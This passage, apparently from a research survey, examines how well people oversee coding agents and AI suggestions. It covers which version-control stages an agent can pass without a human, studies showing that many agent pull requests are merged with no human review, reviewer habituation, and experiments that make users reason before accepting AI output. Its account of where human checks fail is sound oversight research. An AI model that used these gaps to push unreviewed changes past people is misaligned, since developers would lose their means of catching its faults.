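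The next step is to stage the changes, which selects them for the next commit. Git can show the developer each block of changes and prompt them to include it or leave it out. It can also stage every changed file with a single command, without showing any of the changes. An agent with permission to run commands can stage the files, commit them and write the description itself. It normally works on a branch, a separate line of the project's history, so its commits don't change the main version.

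The pull request is the first stage meant for a second reader. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how maintainers assign a reported problem to Copilot, which then writes the change and opens the pull request itself. Some projects block the merge until another person approves, while others let the author merge immediately. After the merge, many companies first release the new version to a small share of users and watch for errors.

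| Stage | Who looks | How to undo it | What an agent can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | The developer, if they open the diff | Editor undo or a snapshot | Edit files |
| Staging | The developer, if they go block by block | Unstage the changes | Stage everything |
| Commit | Nobody has to | Amend it or add a commit that reverses it | Commit and describe the change |
| Branch | Nobody has to | Delete it | Create it and upload it |
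| Pull request | Colleagues, if they choose to | Close it | Open it and answer comments |
| Required approval | At least one other person | Withdraw the approval before the merge | Nothing, unless the rules accept automated approval |
| Merge | Nobody new | Add a commit that reverses the change | Merge, if the rules allow it |
| Gradual release | Engineers who watch error rates | Return to the previous version | Start the release, if it has access |

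### Undoing a mistake and looking for it

Staging, commits and branches make a mistake reversible, while review makes someone look for it. A stage that nobody reads provides only the first.

In the email program example, a change makes messages leave after 83 minutes instead of five seconds. If an agent commits that change, the developer can reverse the commit in seconds, though this gets harder as later work builds on it. But the project's history doesn't show whether the commit is right, so the emails may go out late until a user complains.

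In the earlier calculation, reversibility lowers *L*, the loss from a fault that gets through, and review provides *h*, the chance that someone finds the fault. A lower *L* makes checking less worthwhile, so a developer who can undo everything has a good reason to read less. That is sensible for a throwaway script, but for anything that matters, relying on undo is a mistake, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it.

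Staging block by block shows the developer each change once, so it might serve as a light review. But the developer has to answer the same question over and over, nearly always with yes, and people stopped reading security warnings under similar conditions. No one appears to have measured what share of errors this kind of staging catches. Required approval has a related weakness, because a rule can't ensure that the second person reads the diff before pressing "Approve".

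### What reviewers found before coding agents

In older code inspections, people with assigned roles met to go through a program. Modern code review is a lighter version, as Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) explain in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. A colleague reads the changes in a pull request, comments on particular lines, and approves them or waits for a revision.

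Agarwal and colleagues, citing a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird among others, say that besides finding faults, review spreads knowledge, trains newcomers and keeps a team aware of what is changing.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues reviewers found concerned how easily people could maintain the code, such as poor documentation or a clumsy structure, and 23% concerned how the program worked. These figures don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed, but they do mean that a long list of review comments is weak evidence that someone has checked whether the code works.

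### How often people review agents' pull requests

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counted 230 agent pull requests that GitHub projects merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. It found that 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. Given the sample size, the true share in similar projects could plausibly be from 38% to 51%.

Much larger samples come from AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of this subset received no review, and 59% of the rest had only AI reviewers. Their counts imply that about 84% of the subset had no human reviewer. That is far above 44.3%, but the subset includes pull requests that nobody merged, and about two-thirds of the subset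 came from Codex.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the share without a human reviewer was almost the same, 70% for agents and 69% for people (calculated from the published counts). The 84% therefore doesn't by itself show that people neglect agents' work in particular. But the human comments differed. About 26% of those on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's. The remaining comments weren't all criticism, because Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and approvals of a few letters in the same category as detailed feedback.

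Agarwal and colleagues tracked merged pull requests in a different collection. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% for pull requests written by people, which had stayed steady.

| Count | Pull requests from agents | Period | No human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596, merged or not | 2025 | 84% |
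| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 in repositories that also had human ones | 2025 | 70% (people's: 69%) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged | Mid-2025 | Over 50% (people's: about 14%) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged | Early 2026 | Near 14% (people's: about 14%) |
| Amplifying | 230, merged | May–June 2026 | 44% |

Review probably did not collapse again between early 2026 and May. The projects differ, since Amplifying included any repository that belongs to an organization or has at least ten stars. Small projects may have no second person to review changes.

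The counts also depend on who qualifies as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than people's code; otherwise it gets less. Whether the developer is counted can depend on which account the agent uses. Copilot can open a pull request under its own account, so the developer who asked for the change may appear as a second person. When an agent works through the developer's account, the developer is listed as the author, and the same careful reading isn't recorded as a review. This may be one reason Amplifying found a human reviewer for 78.3% of Copilot's merged pull requests but only 33.3% of Claude Code's.

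A few heavy users may account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the analysis by contributor eliminated this gap. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%.

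Agents' pull requests are also merged quickly. In Amplifying's sample, the median time to merge was 11 minutes for Codex, 25 minutes for Claude Code and 4.3 hours for Cursor. Eleven minutes is enough to review a small fix but not several hundred lines, unless the developer had read the code before opening the pull request.

Merge rates vary just as widely, from 43.3% for Google's agent Jules to 91.5% for Claude Code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that better-known repositories, those with at least 500 stars, merged 61% of 11,048 agent pull requests that had reached a decision. A merge rate is a kind of approval rate. None of these datasets records which pull requests were faulty, so nobody can calculate a catch rate or d′ from them.

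### More approvals and fewer comments

Having a reviewer doesn't guarantee a close reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the first tenth of the reviews to 5.6% in the last tenth, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

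The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date. In the same repositories, approval of people's pull requests fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and their comparison with people's pull requests doesn't follow individual reviewers over time.

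Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because good code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers read as carefully as before. The median wait between opening a pull request and reviewing it also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that reviewers were falling behind.

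This result is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that human review of agents' code became more common, although they describe the two as opposites. Their study measures whether anyone reviewed a change, while this one measures how reviewers responded. More pull requests may be getting a reviewer while each gets a lighter review.

### When an AI reviewer comments first

Many human reviewers now open a pull request that an AI system has already commented on. According to GitHub figures cited in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub involve an agent.

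Tufano and colleagues tested how such comments affect reviewers. They had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs containing planted problems, from wrong calculations to misleading documentation. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch and another third from a review by GPT-4, which identified 42% of the planted problems on average.

Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems with GPT-4's help and 50% without it. If the people and the model had missed problems independently, together they would have found about 71%. Some problems are hard for both, so a gain that large was unlikely, but a gain of zero suggests that people searched less on their own when they had GPT-4's help. Their comments support this. Across all reviews, developers who started from GPT-4's comments commented on 371 different lines, mostly near the places it had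 pointed to, while those who started from nothing commented on 484.

The reviews with AI help were longer and listed more issues, an average of 11.8 instead of 7.7. But two outside developers rated the model's additional issues as less serious than the planted ones. The code's author has to deal with every comment, so the AI help created extra work without raising the catch rate.

In the remaining third of the reviews, the researchers supplied comments that identified every planted problem and told developers that an AI tool had written them. Developers kept nearly all of these comments, so they usually reported every problem. They still took about as long as developers without help, because they had to check each comment against the code. A much better AI reviewer could therefore help people catch many more problems without saving them any time. The researchers didn't plant false comments,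 so the experiment can't show how often developers would have accepted one.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer models find more faults. In small tests described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook faults in every run, including an error in how a list was split into pages. When spotting a fault required knowledge of the program's field, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the fault and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer missed this fault, raised a concern about sorting, and declared the function correct. Each test used only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but a comment like the one about sorting could draw a human reviewer away from the real fault.

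Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before they open a pull request, so that reviewers start with cleaner code. No one has tested whether reviewers then spend more time on deeper problems or trust the code more and read it less.

A randomized trial at Meta in late 2024 supports keeping some AI output away from reviewers, though only as a way to save time. Meta's tool wrote patches to help authors respond to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers who could see these patches spent 5.5% longer looking at the code change. When the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers, the increase disappeared.

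### More pull requests than people can read

The most detailed record of an overloaded review process comes from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 of its pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They had roughly reached that target by April 2026.

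The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without commenting.

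The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the starting shares describe early 2025, pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Those without one rose from 61 to about 245, and those that no human had reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99.

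This didn't produce an obvious rise in broken code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may be because the company let the safest changes through without human review, or because the harm takes longer to appear. If reviewers used to find mostly maintenance problems, losing their comments would make the code harder to work on over several years but cause few reversals in the first few months. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss faults that nobody has noticed.

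Developers at a much larger company report similar pressure. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 of them and surveyed 2,590. Of those surveyed, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Similarly, 47% said reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common, and 19% said they had become less common. One interviewee said of code authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and developers who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to reply.

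AI review tools hadn't relieved this pressure. Respondents who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded people are more likely to turn to such tools. Most who had used AI for reviews still said it made the reviews better and faster, which is possible if the additional pull requests took more time than the tools saved.

The author may also not have read the code. People who write code by hand read it as they go, so the reviewer is its second reader. But 49% of respondents said that authors now fail to explain their own changes more often than before, while 26% said less often. Suppose an author and a reviewer each find half the faults independently. Together they find 75%, but if the author opens the pull request without reading it, the reviewer alone finds 50%. A project that requires one approval would then catch a third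 fewer faults under the same rules.

The trend may extend beyond these two companies, but the evidence is weaker. Osmani cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted AI. He warns that Faros sells products in this market. The starting level isn't given, so the figure could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 50% to 66%.

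### Sign-off by senior engineers

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon's website had had several outages, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times report, which Ars Technica carried as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), cited a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a series of incidents.

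Amazon says the claim about new approval requirements is false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times attributed the sign-off plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The newspaper also saw two versions of an internal document, the later of which omitted a reference to AI-assisted changes (Fortune, 2026).

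Public evidence therefore doesn't establish that the rule ever took effect, and there are no results to judge it by. If Amazon's account is right, a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied to the one incident that involved AI. A senior engineer might have recognized the advice as out of date, but only if the request for approval had included the advice's source.

Other organizations have taken opposite positions on human review. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, which makes a free operating system, require human review of every pull request. The software company StrongDM forbids human review of the code its agents write, in its instructions for those agents. Neither policy comes with published figures on how many faults get through.

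The best argument for senior sign-off is that experienced engineers know the system, and AI reviewers are least reliable on faults that take such knowledge to find. But requiring it gives the extra work to the smallest group. Suppose two senior engineers divide 40 changes a week between them and spend half an hour approving each one. Each engineer then spends ten hours a week on approvals, or 20 if AI doubles the team's output. The typical respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues already spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. At 20 hours, senior engineers would probably approve many changes without comment, unless the rule covered only the riskiest ones.

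## Asking for a reason or a first answer before acceptance

Cognitive forcing makes people do some of the reasoning before they can press "Approve". The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to work through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out another illness before settling on a diagnosis.

Designers have adapted this technique to AI by making users answer before they see the AI's answer, or by showing the AI's answer only on request. Some researchers also count a simple wait as a version of it, since waiting gives users time to think. Other designs make users write a reason for accepting or rejecting a suggestion, predict what a piece of code will do, or fill gaps in an explanation.

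The choice of question can affect whether the programmer notices the fault. In the email example, where a message leaves after 83 minutes instead of five seconds, the editor could ask how long the delay should be and then show the new code, or it could show the code first and ask how long the program will wait. Either question leads the programmer towards the fault. If the editor asks a general question, such as why the change is right, the programmer can answer "it uses the newer command", which is true but misses the fault.

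### Why forcing might work

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from the theory that people make most decisions with quick mental shortcuts and think analytically only when something makes them. On this account, people seldom weigh each AI suggestion separately, and instead rely on the system according to their general impression of how good it is. Adding an explanation to each suggestion may not help, because people can take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent.

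Another account relies only on effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people. How often people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a right answer paid. Vasconcelos and colleagues see cognitive forcing as another way to change the effort involved. A person who has already had to work out an answer can compare it with the AI's with very little extra effort.

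### Answering before the AI does

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing into research on AI-assisted decisions with an online experiment on food. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. People chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates.

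Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestions immediately, with an explanation of how much each one reduced carbohydrates and how similar its flavor was. One version also included a warning when the AI's confidence was low. The three forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Those who answered first could then revise their answer. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored questions in each.

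| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But about half of the people who rejected the AI's wrong ingredient chose another wrong one. On the same questions, people in the forcing designs answered 27% correctly, compared with 49% for people with no AI.

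Forcing did not improve people's results overall. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. That difference may be due to chance, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on the questions it got right offset most of the gain on the questions it got wrong. People did get somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, with sensitivity (d′) rising from about 0.2 to 0.5.

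The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first works better than asking for the suggestion or waiting for it.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them a little less, but these average differences could be due to chance. More clearly, across all the designs, people did best when the AI was wrong if they were using the systems they trusted and liked least. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily pick one that led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

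### Writing a reason for each decision

Asking for a first answer is practical when the answer is one ingredient, but much less practical when it is a page of text, because the user would have to write the page. Writing a reason takes less work. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested asking for a written reason on writing suggestions of the kind an embedded assistant makes.

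The experiment took place during class in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Of the flawed suggestions, one cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the last proposed a structure that doesn't suit a proposal. The screen displayed a note that AI content can include mistakes.

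The main comparison covers 129 students. Of these, 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and 64 did the same but also had to write a brief reason each time. Another 62 students could accept all the suggestions at once, reject them all, or accept only some, as in many commercial tools. The last row of the table excludes the students who accepted everything.

| | All at once | One by one | One by one, with a reason |
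|---|---|---|---|
| Students who accepted all eight | 32.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | n/a | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | n/a | 81% | 86% |
| d′ | n/a | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | n/a | 53 s | 123 s |
| Median time, other students | n/a | 121 s | 297 s |

Having to give a reason raised the catch rate from 35% to 59%, and acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions. The false-rejection rate went from 19% to 14%, a difference that could be chance, so the extra catches did not come from a general reluctance to accept. d′, calculated here from the acceptance rates, more than doubled. In earlier experiments, by contrast, many of the dialogs and approval screens made people reject more good proposals as well as more bad ones.

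When students decided on each suggestion separately but didn't have to give reasons, nearly a third still accepted everything, almost the same share as among students who could accept everything with one choice. This is discouraging for editors that replace "Accept all" with a button beside each edit. But a software fault kept students in the one-choice group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so we don't know whether separate decisions helped the more selective students catch flaws.

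#### What the students wrote

Students could give a reason without thinking much. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, the most common reason was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students applied a rule of thumb, for example that more evidence is always better, without asking whether this evidence was real. Some repeated the AI's claims about the suggestion's benefits. Some students also rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same words, "Not really necessary".

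The 15.6% who accepted everything despite having to give reasons spent a median of 123 seconds on their decisions, about as long as the selective students who didn't have to write anything. Much of that time apparently went into typing.

Even students who correctly rejected the made-up theory often had weak reasons. Only 14 mentioned that it might be false, while 24 said that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those 24 gave no other reason. A student who rejects an invented source because it disagrees with the proposal may well accept one that agrees. In the catch rate, this student and one who looked up the reference count as equally successful.

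Students gave better reasons when judging the illogical conclusion, and most who rejected it correctly identified the error. They could find that error by reading the suggestion closely, whereas a fictitious reference looks real unless the reader searches for it or already knows the field. Asking for a written reason makes people use what they know, but it doesn't give them missing facts. The InkSync editor's warnings addressed this gap by suggesting web searches.

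#### Reasoning, time or suspicion

It isn't clear that the reasoning itself produced the gain. Writing a reason takes time, and people who look at a suggestion for longer may notice more. Students may also take the request as a hint that some suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues argue against the last explanation because students who were merely suspicious would also have rejected more of the sound suggestions. That rules out indiscriminate suspicion, but a hint could also make students read more carefully, which would produce the same gain. Tao and colleagues suggest a test in which some students write something equally long that doesn't evaluate the suggestion.

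Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so students had many chances to notice a flaw. The activity was also ungraded. Students might write better reasons if a teacher were going to read them, in which case the experiment understates the effect. Tao and colleagues also did not measure whether the revised proposals were better.

### Questioning the assistant's plan

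For longer tasks, an assistant may first present a plan, and a mistake in the plan affects everything that follows. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question about such plans in an online experiment with 214 people. Participants judged an AI plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps) that carried over into the draft.

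One group answered questions about assumptions. Each user selected a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it, either from a list or in their own words. A second group answered "what if" questions, for which each user chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds, and a control group just pressed "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

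People who questioned assumptions missed the fewest errors and people who answered "what if" questions missed the most, a statistically reliable difference. But neither of these groups, nor the group that did both, differed reliably from the control group. The experiment therefore supports asking people to question assumptions rather than answer "what if" questions, but it gives only weak evidence that either is better than asking nothing. People who questioned assumptions were also the least likely to reject a good plan, though those differences between groups could be due to chance.

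A statistical model in the appendix makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for the task and for differences between people, it gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the "what if" group. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as consistent with the main result, but as written it is not. They may have coded the outcome backwards, since the model also reverses which tasks were hard. If so, the model would show an advantage for the assumptions group over the control group, which was asked no question. The simpler comparison showed no such advantage. The finding is best treated as tentative until this is resolved.

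Assumptions may be easier to check because the user can compare each one with the task. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When a question about assumptions appeared on the screen, this person noticed that the plan relied on information missing from the source material. A "what if" question requires the user to imagine a different plan and follow its consequences, which can take a lot of effort without revealing whether the actual plan is wrong.

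Users rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although the combination did not reliably reduce missed errors and felt more demanding than questioning assumptions alone. Ghosh and colleagues also say that users found "what if" questions more helpful than assumptions, but the difference was not reliable in their own test. In the interviews, six of the 12 people preferred assumptions and four preferred "what if" questions.

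The interviews also showed that only four of the 12 people read the plan before the draft. Five concentrated on the draft, and three looked back at the plan only occasionally. The questions made people return to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. In this study, though, the draft was already on the screen. A user approving a coding agent's plan has only the plan to read, but also has less evidence of where it might go wrong.

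### Predicting what code will do

For code, the user can be asked to work out what the program does. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, built seven exercises that students had to complete before they could use a solution written by an AI:

- type over the code line by line, with an explanation of each part
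- put scrambled lines in the right order
- find and fix three or four errors added to the code
- write the code from an outline in plain language
- answer questions about parts of the code
- decide what each step should do before seeing the line that does it
- trace the program as it runs and predict the values it produces

Tracing fits the email example most directly. To predict when the email would be sent, a programmer would have to combine the delay of 5000 with the fact that the command counts in seconds. But this works only if the software prompts for the right value at the right line.

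The experiments measured learning, not whether people caught bad code. All of the AI's solutions were correct, except for errors added on purpose for one exercise. In the first experiment, 82 students practiced with one of the exercises or with ordinary AI code and an explanation, then wrote similar programs without help. Students who decided each step before seeing it averaged 58%, compared with 32% for those who got the code directly. Those who ordered lines and those who traced code both averaged 54%. With only ten or eleven students per group, none of these differences was statistically reliable.

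In a second experiment, 42 students tried improved versions of two exercises as well as ordinary AI code. They scored an average of 64% when tracing, 58% with ordinary code and 55% when deciding each step. This ranking differed from the first experiment's, but the differences in scores could again be due to chance. Students took an average of about 8 minutes with ordinary code, 14 when deciding each step and 21 when tracing.

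Kazemitabaar and colleagues nevertheless recommend having students decide each step, because those who did so judged their own ability more accurately. The correlation between students' confidence and their later scores was 0.26 with that exercise, against 0.16 for ordinary code and 0.15 for tracing. All three correlations are weak and the first is only slightly stronger, which is little reason to add six minutes to a task.

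In the first experiment, students who got the code directly ran it an average of 3.9 times afterwards, compared with 0.6 times for those who had traced it and 0.3 times for those who had written it from an outline. The last two groups may have had less need to run it, since their exercises already involved running or checking the code. But if an exercise makes people feel that they have finished checking, it could replace a test that would have exposed a fault. A tool that asks for a prediction should therefore run the code afterwards and show whether the prediction was right.

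Finding added errors was the exercise closest to real review, but students rated their frustration with it at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for ordinary code. Several said the errors confused them, and one complained that the hints became "straight-up corrections". These students were learning difficult material, so professional programmers might find the exercise easier.

### When the question comes from the same AI

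If an AI generates wrong code, its questions about that code may also be wrong. In the exercise where students decided each step, the system compared their answers with the solution it had already generated. Students with a different but valid approach had to guess the AI's approach, and several complained. If the AI's solution were wrong, the system could mark a correct answer as a mistake and lead the student towards the error. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest testing the code first and involving the user only if it passes, which would help with errors that the tests cover.

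*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related criticism of the designs by Buçinca and colleagues. To make people think, these designs withhold the machine's recommendation, but the explanation still covers only that recommendation, so a person who has thought of another option gets no help in judging it. For an AI draft, a more useful screen might give the evidence for and against each option, including the user's own.

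Another form of forcing leaves out part of the explanation so that the user has to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they did better still with a full one.

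This is evidence against making explanations deliberately incomplete, at least for tasks like these. It may also seem to contradict the food experiment, where people with full explanations followed most of the wrong suggestions. The two results may be reconciled by Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which an explanation helps if it makes the answer take less effort to check. A reader can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, or a grammar correction by applying the rule. In the food experiment, the explanation compared replacements for an ingredient that the AI had chosen wrongly, so reading it carefully did little to reveal the mistake.

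### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing helps some people more than others. They split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire about need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who chose the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

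The gap was much smaller for the easier part of the task. The share who found the main source of carbohydrates rose from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. With forcing, both groups also followed wrong suggestions less often. The rate fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, but only the drop among high scorers was statistically reliable. A reliable effect in one group and an uncertain one in the other doesn't show that the effects differ. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence of unequal benefit than it first appears, although the experiments on partial explanations also found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations.

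High scorers, who gained most from the forcing designs, trusted them less than immediate explanations (3.56 compared with 3.89 out of 5) and liked them less. Low scorers rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. The idea is worth testing, but these results don't establish it.

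Differences in knowledge could create a larger gap between people than differences in how much they enjoy thinking. Some students in the writing experiment recognized the invented theory because they knew the field. Tao and colleagues worry that required reasons mostly help people who are already well prepared, but they couldn't check this because their data were anonymous and they hadn't tested students' knowledge beforehand. The same problem would arise with code, since a programmer who doesn't know that two commands use different units can still explain at length why the change looks right.

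### Required reasons in daily use

Buçinca and colleagues, Tao and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues each measured people's decisions in a single session. The food experiment took about 15 minutes, the students judged eight suggestions, and the experiment on plans lasted about an hour. Bad suggestions were common in all three. At work, people would face the same question hundreds of times, usually about a good draft.

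The added time is easier to estimate than the benefit. In the writing experiment, selective students who gave reasons took about three minutes longer over the eight suggestions than those who didn't, or 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, someone who handles 40 suggestions a day would spend about 15 more minutes on them. If 2 in 100 were bad and the catch rate rose by 24 percentage points, as in the experiment, they would stop about one more bad suggestion every five working days, for about 75 minutes of extra work. That could be worthwhile for a contract or a change to a payment system, but it isn't for routine email.

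Longer reasons would take much more writing. According to Tao and colleagues, some instructors in Australia require students to justify each decision about AI output in 50 to 75 words. For eight suggestions, that would be 400 to 600 words, while the proposals in the experiment averaged only 359 words.

The benefit would probably shrink with practice. Unlike a click, a reason requires a person who takes it seriously to look at the particular suggestion. The security dialogs that held up best under repetition also made people handle the text that had changed. But a person can type "looks good" without reading anything, and some students fell back on a stock phrase within eight suggestions. Under time pressure, people could also ask the assistant to write the reason. Habituation would then affect the reason box much as it affects an "Allow" button, except that each response would take longer.

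People may stop writing real reasons if nobody uses them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that pay affects overreliance, which suggests that people make more effort when a correct decision matters to them. Tao and colleagues propose using students' reasons in grading and feedback. In a software team, the reason could go into the pull request, where the reviewer could see what the change is supposed to do. Reviewers of AI-written code often lack that information, so the reason would be useful even when the author had found no fault.

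Buçinca and colleagues would reserve the most demanding designs for the small share of decisions they are likely to improve. That would limit effort and repetition if the software could identify those decisions. Specific questions would also help, because "Which source confirms this date?" is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Why did you accept this?", and another person can check the answer. A team that asks for general reasons can at least count how many are identical.

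## Holding back the draft, or holding back its effect

A holdback can delay a draft or delay the effect of a draft the user has accepted. Both delays are friction points. Researchers also use "holdback" to mean withholding help from randomly chosen people or cases, which is a way to measure whether a tool or a friction point works.

### Unlocking the draft by starting to write

A fixed delay makes everyone wait, including people who already know what they want to say. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a delay that ends once the writer has made a start. In their Engage-to-Unlock design, the assistant at first gives guidance but doesn't write the text. A language model checks the user's essay for a position and at least one supporting argument. Once the essay has both, the user can switch to a mode that writes text on request. An email assistant could similarly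 hold back its draft until the user had typed something like "no, because the deadline clashes with the audit".

In the experiment, 398 participants first wrote at least 200 words about the four-day workweek, using summaries of four sources. Then, without AI help, they judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained a planted fault, either a misreport of the evidence or a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

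One group wrote without AI, another had an ordinary chatbot from the start, and a third used Engage-to-Unlock. In the fourth group, the text generator unlocked after each person had waited as long as a matched person in the Engage-to-Unlock group had taken, whatever they had written by then. Comparing the last two groups was meant to separate the effect of starting to write from the effect of waiting.

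| | No AI | Chatbot from the start | Unlocked by writing | Unlocked by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Average time writing | 22.6 min | 23.3 min | 28.0 min | 27.6 min |
| Average time judging passages | 21.0 min | 22.2 min | 17.4 min | 20.3 min |
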